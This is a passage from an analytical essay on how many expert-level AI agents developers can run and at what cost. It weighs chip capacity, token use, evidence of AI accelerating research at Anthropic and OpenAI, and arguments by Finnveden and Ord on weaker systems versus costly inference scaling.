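The same account reports that when the index was tested on an actual model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half the predicted throughput. If the October estimate were too high by the same factor, its range would fall to between 16 and 86 million. The estimate may not be that far off, because Li's inputs included serving benchmarks, which measure what systems achieve in practice.

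No single developer will have all of these chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company with OpenAI's share of the hardware in Li's estimate could run between 3 and 26 million frontier-model agents if it stopped all training and research. If it used 44% of its chips to run models, as OpenAI did in the 2025 estimate, it could run between 1.5 and 11 million.

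A company's share of the world's computing power may differ from its share of the AI agents that could be run. Epoch AI (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by peak arithmetic speed, which doesn't account for memory. According to iXBT, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. A developer with mostly Blackwell chips could therefore run a larger share of agents than its share of computing power suggests.

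### How many are running

Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal research platform. If each worked through nights and weekends, they would put in as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, a large workforce for a company of Anthropic's size.

The 30,000 agents are also far below capacity. A developer with OpenAI's share of the chips in Li's estimate could run 50 to 400 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of those chips had not been shipped by September 2026 and the 30,000 excludes Anthropic's customers and its other internal platforms. A proper measurement would compare one company's capacity with its deployment on the same day, but the published figures come from different companies and dates.

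Other developers' figures suggest that internal use is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This spending could rise without more copies running at once if researchers chose more expensive models or gave them longer jobs. But doubling every month amounts to about 4,000-fold growth in a year, while the world's capacity for agents grew less than fivefold in the year to mid-2026. If agents accounted for most of the spending, the growth would have to slow soon or take chips from other work.

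Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* reports Google's statement that its internal AI developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May. Dividing 3 trillion by GPT-5's 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day would give 375,000 to 3.75 million workers.

That result is almost certainly too high, because most of the tokens that agents process are text they have already read. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new step. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, this rereading made up more than 85% of agents' tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-centre consultancy found that rereading made up 96% of the input to its own coding agents. Epoch AI treated GPT-5's tokens as newly written text, so the division should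 include only new tokens. If 15% of the tokens from Google's tools were new, the result falls to between 56,000 and 560,000 workers. The share at Google could be quite different, and Google's models may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5.

Agents have also overtaken people in token use on OpenRouter. In August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day and people used 1.4 trillion, after agents first matched people in February. OpenRouter classifies traffic using a score based on signals such as how often an account calls other software, and it puts some traffic in a mixed category. Cached text accounts for nearly all of the relative growth in token use, so the number of agents at work probably grew much more slowly than the number of tokens.

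Chips that could run agents are instead answering chat messages, making video or training new models, so deployment can fall short of capacity without most chips sitting idle. Epoch AI's work on a possible compute crunch found that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply. To run more agents, chip owners would have to give up some of their other uses, and a developer may never do so if those uses are more valuable.

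### Speed, waiting and human help

Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out speed. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a programmer an hour. At 100 tokens per second, a common rate for leading models, one copy would need between 17 minutes and nearly three hours, so it could be up to 3.6 times as fast as the programmer or take almost three times as long. Li and Bye count each agent as 4.2 employees, which assumes that a copy gets as much done in an hour as a person. With GPT-5's range of speeds, a copy would count as 1.5 to 15 employees.

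A running copy may also be waiting for an hour-long test to finish or for a person to approve a purchase. AA-AgentPerf includes pauses for calls to other programs, but their median length is one second. A copy that waits all weekend for its manager's answer does much less work in its 168-hour week than the conversion assumes.

The total also depends on how a company organises the work, so two companies with identical hardware and the same model could get very different amounts of work from it. Lee reports an experiment by a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, in which an agent that kept reviewing and revising its own answers used 136.5 times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82%. The team used Llama 3.1, an older model, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

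Failures reduce the count by more than the failure rate, because someone also has to find them. Heffernan reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found agents succeeded on about 66% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, up from 12%. An agent that succeeds two times in three needs about 150 attempts to finish 100 jobs, and someone has to identify the 50 that failed. If a person spent ten minutes checking each hour-long task, checking the work of 7 million digital workers would occupy more than a million people. Programmers can automate some of this checking with tests, but a lawyer usually has to read a drafted contract.

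### Which work the copies can already do

The "many copies" part of "many copies of human-expert-level systems" is already true. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are enough to establish this, and there is already capacity for far more. Whether the copies perform at expert level depends on the task.

The strongest case for counting existing systems as expert-equivalent workers is in software work with a clear specification and a result that is easy to check. In April 2026 Adamczewski and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had independently rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for analysing biological data, a job they believed would take a human engineer weeks. By the 2025 estimate, a debugging job that costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's time cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. But in a rebuilding task the original program shows what the new one should do. Success at rebuilding is therefore weak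 evidence that a system can work out what to build, as an engineer must when a client has only a vague idea of what they want.

Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Human mathematicians chose the problems and put their names to the results, so these figures are much stronger evidence that AI can do parts of an expert's job than that it can do the whole job.

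One in five American workers in an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. This shows AI has taken over some of the tasks people delegate, but the workers who used to delegate them still decide what needs doing. Brand and Burnham reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work for Epoch AI in February 2026 and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

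Even in AI research, where developers have the strongest reason to use their own systems, AI cannot yet do the whole job. In October 2026, Owen and Bye of Epoch AI answered "not yet" to whether AI could automate AI research and development. A developer can therefore have tens of thousands of copies doing expert-level tasks without any copy meeting the definition of a human-expert-level system. The 2025 estimate of 7 million workers is best understood as a quantity of finished tasks, mostly short ones, and many of those workers could not have replaced a single employee.

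## The case that many weaker systems come first

Anthropic's 30,000 research agents can't yet take over a researcher's whole job, and the world has enough hardware to run far more of them. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden argued that AI would change the world under roughly these conditions. He expected that, before any system was broadly better than human experts, there would be a vast supply of AI thinking that was mediocre by expert standards or good only at particular tasks.

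His argument is about AI research. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can run far more AI thinking than there are human researchers.
2. Large numbers of copies, or long deliberation by one copy, can make up for some lack of individual ability.
3. As models improve, AI will therefore overtake human researchers in total output while each unit of its thinking is still worth less than theirs.

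### When AI draws level

In Finnveden's example, a quarter of the world's 2023 chips could produce 23 million tokens per second. About 10,000 people worked at the leading AI developers, so that is 2,300 tokens for every second of a researcher's time. If each token were worth a full second of a researcher's time, AI would do 2,300 times as much research as people. AI must therefore match people's research output earlier, when a token is worth about 1/2,300 of a researcher's second.

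How much less depends on what extra numbers add. Suppose that

research output = quality of each unit of thinking × (number of units)ᵃ.

If a is 1, output is proportional to labour, and AI matches human output when a token is worth 1/2,300 of a researcher-second. If a is ½, output grows with the square root of labour, so a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the output. The square root of 10,000 is 100 and the square root of 23 million is about 4,800, so AI matches human output when a token is worth about 1/48 of a researcher-second.

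| How output grows with numbers | Value of a token when AI draws level |
|---|---|
| In proportion (a = 1) | 1/2,300 of a researcher-second |
| With the square root (a = ½) | About 1/48 |
| With the fourth root (a = ¼) | About 1/7 |
| Not at all (a = 0) | A full researcher-second |

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a* for AI research. The ratio of 2,300 is also rough. Counting all the hardware as working on research overstates AI's capacity relative to people's, but leaving out hardware growth since 2023 and the fact that people don't work around the clock understates it.

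The formula also applies the exponent a to the number of researchers but not to their quality. If ten poor researchers could always replace one good one, the exponent would apply to quality too, and AI would match human researchers at 1/2,300 of their quality, whatever the value of a. The argument therefore depends less on diminishing returns in general than on whether quantity can substitute for quality.

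The answer affects how long weaker systems would do most of the research. If each generation of models made a token ten times as valuable, AI would draw level more than three generations before a token matched a researcher-second. With the square root, the gap would be less than two generations.

A commenter on Finnveden's essay reaches a similar conclusion from prices. AI tokens are so cheap that when AI research first costs no more than human research of the same value, the AI will probably use many more tokens than a person would. This argument doesn't assume that anyone will devote a quarter of the world's chips to research.

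### Whether numbers can replace ability

Finnveden says in a footnote that his conclusion relies on numbers or speed making up for a lack of intelligence. Without that assumption, he writes, people might dominate AI research until AIs "get it", after which AIs would dominate it by a huge margin. There would then be no period in which weaker systems do most of the work.

He lists several ways the substitution could work. A model can think for much longer than a skilled person would need. It can split a problem into small pieces and give them to other copies of itself. Or many copies can propose solutions, and some procedure can pick the best.

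Picking the best of many answers works well when answers are easy to check. If a model finds a working repair for a program once in a hundred tries, 460 independent tries give it a 99% chance of finding at least one, and an automatic test can identify it. But more tries don't help if the model never thinks of the right repair. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, more tries only add answers to read.

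Figures quoted in the comments on the essay suggest how much extra thinking a model may need to improve its results. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as many tokens, which roughly halved its failures. On a test of repairing real software, a leading system in late 2024 used a median of 2.6 million tokens per repair. At Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, that equals eleven working days of thought, although some of the tokens may have been text the system was rereading. A model that thinks this inefficiently can still be useful if its tokens are cheap enough.

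A later review of the essay objects that long deliberation can change what a model is able to do, so the result may not look like "lots of mediocre thinking". Finnveden replied that he would still use that description when many weak steps add up to something as useful as better thinking. He had said in the essay that such a system might look like a single very able AI from the outside. His reply preserves the argument but makes "many" ambiguous, because a developer whose hardware spends a whole day on one problem has a great deal of AI thinking but perhaps only one expert.

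*AGIs as collectives* gives a reason to think that many AIs could achieve more than any one of them. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, but millions of humans did it by accumulating knowledge over generations. Copies of an AI could likewise share what they learn. However, large numbers of chimpanzees never took over the world, so the members of a group may need a certain level of ability before their discoveries start to accumulate.

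The strongest objection is that small differences in skill multiply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era blog essay, gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, which the essay offers as one reason a talented individual sometimes outperforms a mediocre team. If each of eleven layers doubled the effort weaker workers needed, they would need about 2,000 times as much, cancelling nearly all of AI's numerical advantage.

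The essay also suggests that an AI can go from incompetent to highly competent at a task within one generation of models. Finnveden's argument depends on the value of a token rising gradually enough for AI to spend some time between those levels. If that value jumped from almost nothing to a researcher's level in a single generation, AI would overtake people with no period of weaker systems first.

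### Work that has to happen in order

Finnveden was unsure whether anyone could divide research into enough tasks to keep so many parallel streams busy. Ten copies can explore ten approaches at once and then read one another's notes almost immediately, because a model reads much faster than it writes. But some steps have to wait for others, as when a researcher needs an experiment to finish before analysing its results.

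Speed helps with this kind of work even where adding more copies doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that a copy running at 50 tokens per second thinks about six times as fast as a person. The square-root calculation leaves this out because it treats every token as a separate worker. Finnveden's hardware could run 460,000 such copies, or 46 for each of the 10,000 researchers. If the square root applied only to the number of copies, AI would match the researchers once its thinking was about 1/40 as good as a person's per token. If each token counts as a worker, the figure is about one-sixth. Allowing for speed makes the case for weaker systems coming first a good deal stronger.

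However, thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein, all working on one project, would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. The computing hardware for those experiments limits progress no matter who designs them.

Human review can also slow the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint. Anthropic described this as an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI instantly did the work that used to take nine-tenths of a project's time and left the rest unchanged, the project would still take at least a tenth as long as before,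 however many copies the company ran.

### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research and development AI now does. Its index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

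Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings set too low a bar for what counts as leading, the figure would be too high, though the rise in six months is so large that this alone seems unlikely to explain it. The index measures how people and AI divide the work, but a company could gain very little from handing over a quarter of its tasks if those were the easy ones.

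OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June.

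Agents at OpenAI now work more hours than its researchers. If the hours simply added up, the agents would match the researchers' output once an hour of agent time was worth about a third of an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI doesn't claim this, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio of agent hours to researcher hours measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. The ratio is also well below what the hardware argument allows. At 100 tokens per second, 3.1 agents would write at most 310 tokens per researcher-second, about a seventh of the 2,300 in that argument.

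The agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the real success rate could be lower or higher. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. They seem much better at troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

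The best outside evidence on results comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

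If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of the 2, or about 40% of current progress. By this estimate, AI doesn't yet contribute more than people do, though it is close. The estimate is rough, because AI was already helping before October 2025 and much of its value comes from making researchers faster.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to protect information that might help other developers. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is hard to see without counting models the company has not released. He also reports that the AI safety researcher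 Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even the low end of METR's interval would be surprising given that forecast.

Staff at Anthropic gave a far higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. But if the staff were even roughly right, most of their extra work was not turning into faster progress.

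### Two research questions nobody had published on

Benchmarks and internal records mostly cover work that someone has already specified. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research where nobody had specified the steps. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles what a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

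The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the research was poor. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and one author called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

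The agents' mistakes bear directly on whether a larger number of systems can make up for lower ability. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours after small, inconclusive tests. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods and stopped exploring after five hours. Neither spent even half its budget for model use, so both could have done more thinking, but they didn't recognise that they needed to.

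Generating many papers and selecting the best might still work. AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, which suggests that a model may be able to recognise weak research before it can produce strong research. But Kirgis and colleagues can't establish this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The agents also made little use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats to their claims and continuing with the same approach.

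Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed similarly on one of the questions. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence available that plenty of computation and competent engineering are not yet enough to make an AI a good researcher.

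### More code than progress

Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that the productivity gain is unclear. Some of the extra code may be needlessly long or serve projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the effort. METR estimates that the company's models improve about twice as fast, which suggests that the final effect may be much smaller than the increase in code.

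Suppose a software company wrote 16 times as much code with AI but released only twice as many products. Its releases would have grown as the fourth root of its code output. If research followed the same pattern, a token would have to be worth about a seventh of a researcher-second before AI drew level, a much higher bar than 1/2,300. A real company's releases might catch up once it had reorganised around cheaper code, but someone would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

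### One task at a time

Finnveden thought it plausible that many weak AIs would never combine into something like a human researcher. AI might instead automate one task at a time, and the tasks where it is worse than people might never matter much. This is why his title includes "specialized" AIs as well as mediocre ones. A specialized system might repair a crashed experiment as well as any engineer, without relying on numbers to make up for low ability, yet be unable to choose the next experiment.

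The evidence fits this version better. At OpenAI, agents do much of the coding and troubleshooting while people choose the priorities. In the NeurIPS experiment, agents ran the experiments but misjudged the value of the results. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

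The boundary between these kinds of work is moving quickly. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent's success rate. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the rate rose from 65% to 90% on routine problems and from under 20% to 76% on open-ended ones, where neither the solution nor the criteria for success were clear. A language model sorted the problems by difficulty, and an open-ended coding problem may be much easier than a week of research. Still, an increase this large in eight months probably came more from better models than from more copies of the old ones.

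Many systems weaker than experts are therefore already having a large effect on one industry. If METR is right, they have gone a long way towards doubling the pace of progress at one of its leading companies. This supports Finnveden's prediction that AI would matter a great deal before it was broadly better than experts. But the effect is still far smaller than that of the industrial revolution, and people still do the parts of research that large numbers of weaker systems haven't yet been able to take over. Finnveden's stronger claim, that AI will overtake human researchers while its thinking is still much worse than theirs, remains unproven.

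Researchers could test that claim more directly by giving the same model ten and then a hundred times as many independent attempts at the same unpublished question. AI reviewers would choose one paper from each set for the original authors to grade. If the chosen papers improved steadily with the number of attempts, more attempts would be making up for some of the missing judgement. If only a better model produced an acceptable paper, people might continue to lead AI research until systems close to expert level arrived.

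## The case that the first expert-level systems are few and costly

A model that falls short of expert level can sometimes reach it by thinking for much longer. If the first expert-level systems work this way, each will need a lot of hardware, and a developer will be able to run only a small fraction of the copies that forecasts based on training compute suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

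At the time, leading developers had reportedly gained little from scaling pre-training (the initial training on text) well beyond GPT-4's level. OpenAI's o1 suggested another way to improve models, because it did better when given more time to think. Ord asked what would happen if most further progress came from such inference scaling.

### Fewer workers from the same chips

If a model has to write 100 times as many tokens to do a task at expert level, its training hardware can complete only 1% as many tasks in the same time. Finnveden's hypothetical cluster, which had room for about 460,000 copies, could then do the work of 4,600. It could still run all 460,000, but each would take 100 times as long to finish a task, or 100 of them would have to share one. Ord's argument is therefore more about the number of expert-equivalent workers than the number of copies.

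He gives a rule of thumb for how much ability the extra thinking buys:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 100 times more inference is two orders of magnitude. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, which means the model performs as if its developer had used about 25 times more computation in pre-training. The 0.7 is approximate. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference was often worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, so a hundredfold increase could be worth about 10 to 100 times more.

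The developer could instead get the same ability by doing 25 times as much pre-training. To finish in the same time, it would need 25 times as many chips, which under the Chinchilla rule could run five times as many copies as before. Inference scaling would reduce the number of copies to a hundredth of the original. But a developer that can't buy 25 times as many chips may have to settle for inference scaling.

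Ord expects longer thinking to help most with tasks that people also reason through methodically for a long time, and whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques stop helping beyond some point, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more computation might waste most of it. But developers were raising these limits quickly. OpenAI's o3 made use of about 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

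A user can also devote a lot of computation to a hard proof and nothing extra to an email. If one step in a hundred needs 1,000 times the usual computation, the whole job needs only about 11 times as much as usual. If one step in ten is that hard, the job needs about 100 times as much. There might therefore be enough computation to run only a few copies of a system on mathematics, but fairly many on bookkeeping.

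### One expert answer and a whole workforce

Ord's appendix explains why a developer might have an expert-level system and still be unable to use it much. Leaving out constant factors, the computation an AI uses over its lifetime is roughly

ND + post-training + dNI,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, d is the number of answers the model gives and I is the number of tokens per answer. His rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. At that length, answering questions uses more computation than pre-training did once the model has given 10 billion answers. At 100,000 tokens per answer, it does so after 100 million.

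If the developer asks only one question, the model can write trillions of tokens without changing the total much. A developer can therefore learn that its model can do an expert's work long before it can afford much of that work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 in an expensive setting on the ARC-AGI test. A developer can afford that for an announcement, but it is far too expensive for routine work.

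Tom Davidson anticipated such a stage in a footnote to his 2023 report on how quickly AI might take off. He thought that when AI could first do every task, it would need a huge amount of compute to run, so the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one. The same report contains his scenario with 3 trillion copies. Both can be true if the small workforce comes first and better software then greatly reduces the compute each worker needs.

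The size of the first workforce depends on the starting estimate. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers. Even 1% of that is 70,000, or seven times the combined staff of all the leading AI developers at the time. For the same hardware to run only thirty workers, each task would have to use about 230,000 times as much computation as it did with GPT-5. An hour of debugging that cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 would then cost between $230,000 and $2.3 million. Nobody would pay that much for debugging, but a company might pay it for a discovery.

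A hundredfold increase is much easier to imagine, and would raise the price of the same hour to between $100 and $1,000, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. Ord likewise thinks that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. On earlier trends, he would have expected such systems to cost much less than human labour, allowing their developers to rent chips for more copies with the profits. A system that cost $1,000 an hour to do work worth $100 an hour would make no profits. Because AI is better at some jobs than others, Ord suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system that can do it better than a person costs more than the person's wages.

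### Training the costly answers into a cheaper model

But developers can also use the extra thinking during training. They can let a model work on a problem for a long time, keep the best solution and train a new model to produce it directly. Users then get that solution at close to the ordinary price. In programming, developers can use tests to pick out the best solutions. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, putting them through several rounds of editing and keeping only the most original and accurate ones.

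DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to estimate which moves a skilled player might make and who was likely to win. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which made the program a much stronger player. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the program chose with search, and used the improved network in a new search. After 36 hours, the program with search was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol.

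After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 5,185. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

The 3,055 rating matters most for the cost of expert-level AI. Within 40 days, DeepMind went from play that needed thousands of network calls per move to professional-level play that needed only one. Superhuman play still needed many calls per move, because the network alone never learned to play as well as it did with search. If language models followed the same course, human-level work would quickly become cheap, and only work beyond human level would still need large amounts of inference.

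Language models may not improve the way AlphaGo Zero did. A game of Go has a clear winner, while a lawyer may not learn for years whether a contract was well drafted. Ord regards AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept, but adds that the process might soon stop producing improvements, need ever larger models or take years of engineering.

Ord has since given another reason to expect high running costs to persist, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises and answers. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, training makes a harder task possible, but the user still pays for the long output every time. He also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times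 more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. If that trend held, he estimates, matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI accepts much of the first argument. Rebuilding a program takes many steps, and a model can't skip them by having better intuition. But Epoch gives the 10,000 figure little weight, because the chart has few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis. Newer training methods may also do better. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one as computation increased.

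Its main reply to Ord is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly, even when every user pays for inference, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer words, and chips improve.

### What a given level of ability costs

Gundlach and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a test, and estimated how the cost of reaching the same score changed over time. Measuring the cost of a whole test matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token than an older model and still cost more per answer.

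Among the models that offered the best results for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and about 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. Repairing real software is the closest of the three to a professional's work, but the estimate for it is uncertain. The central figure is a 4.7-fold fall a year. With only 13 data points, the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and a figure below 1 means that the price rose.

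The cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year over the same period. Developers made it much cheaper to match the previous year's best results, but they kept using more computation to surpass them.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending. On the science test, record scores rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, which supports Ord's account. On mathematics and software, they rose only 14% and 12% faster. Reinforcement learning may have improved those scores without directly making the models more expensive to run, which would count against Ord's view that its benefits come mainly through longer outputs.

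The price fell fastest for the strongest models, by 31-fold a year in the highest range of science scores compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first expert-level systems would start at the top of the range, so their costs might fall at the faster rate. However, test scores are a narrow measure. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

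Epoch AI's example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, if it cost $50,000 to have the first capable AI copy the web interface of a complex economic model, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

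Some of the fall in prices comes from competition shrinking profit margins, which doesn't reduce what a developer spends to run its own model. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models, which should sell for close to their running cost because anyone can run them. Prices for these fell about 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their science estimate of 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and notes that it is close to the rate at which pre-training has become more efficient.

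A broader price index fell much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token, adjusted for model ability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a 1.7-fold annual improvement. The fall came in a few months of 2025, when developers released cheap, capable new models, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's index covers the list prices of all the models in his data, whereas the faster estimates follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of ability. This explains only part of the difference in their rates, because the lowest price among models above the 75th percentile of ability in January 2025 still fell only about 2.3-fold a year. That figure is based on the price per token, so it leaves out any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

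The price per completed task would be a more useful measure for expert-level work, but Zhu's data on it are inconclusive. One of his three estimates shows the price falling and two show it rising, and all have intervals that include no change. The number of tokens per task came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months too. In November 2026 he withdrew a result on price per task that had appeared in the paper's first version. His data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's thirteenfold estimate, so they neither support nor refute it.

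### Longer jobs or dearer work

The cost of running a model can rise because it uses more compute on the same task or because it takes on a larger task. Only the first makes the same work more expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws this distinction and concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable inference scaling. Larger tasks can't explain the rising cost of record scores on the science test, though, because the questions stayed the same.

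In a separate article, Redwood Research compares the cost of AI with that of human labour. At the task length where a leading model succeeds half the time, the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share hasn't risen as that length has grown. If the share stays the same until models reach expert level, the first expert-level systems will be cheap.

Ord's figures for 2025 models are much less favourable. He estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a person would. The estimates may differ partly because the analyses allow different amounts of spending on a model, and the last gains in ability can be very expensive. A system that reached expert level only through inference scaling would be working near the limit of its ability, so its costs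 might be closer to Ord's figures than to Redwood Research's.

Costs can rise quickly when an agent has to retry long tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work and completes a ten-hour task half the time. It would complete a fifty-hour task about once in 32 attempts and a hundred-hour task about once in 1,024. If each attempt costs 3% of a person's wages for the same task, the fifty-hour task costs about as much as hiring a person and the hundred-hour task about 31 times as much, even if finding the successful attempt costs nothing. If computation were ten times cheaper, the hundred-hour task would still cost about three times as much as hiring a person.

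A more reliable model would help far more. If the agent could complete a twenty-hour task half the time, it would need only 32 attempts at the hundred-hour task instead of 1,024. According to Redwood Research, the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every few months. Expert work done through repeated attempts would therefore be very expensive, but probably only for a short time.

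### How long a hundredfold shortage lasts

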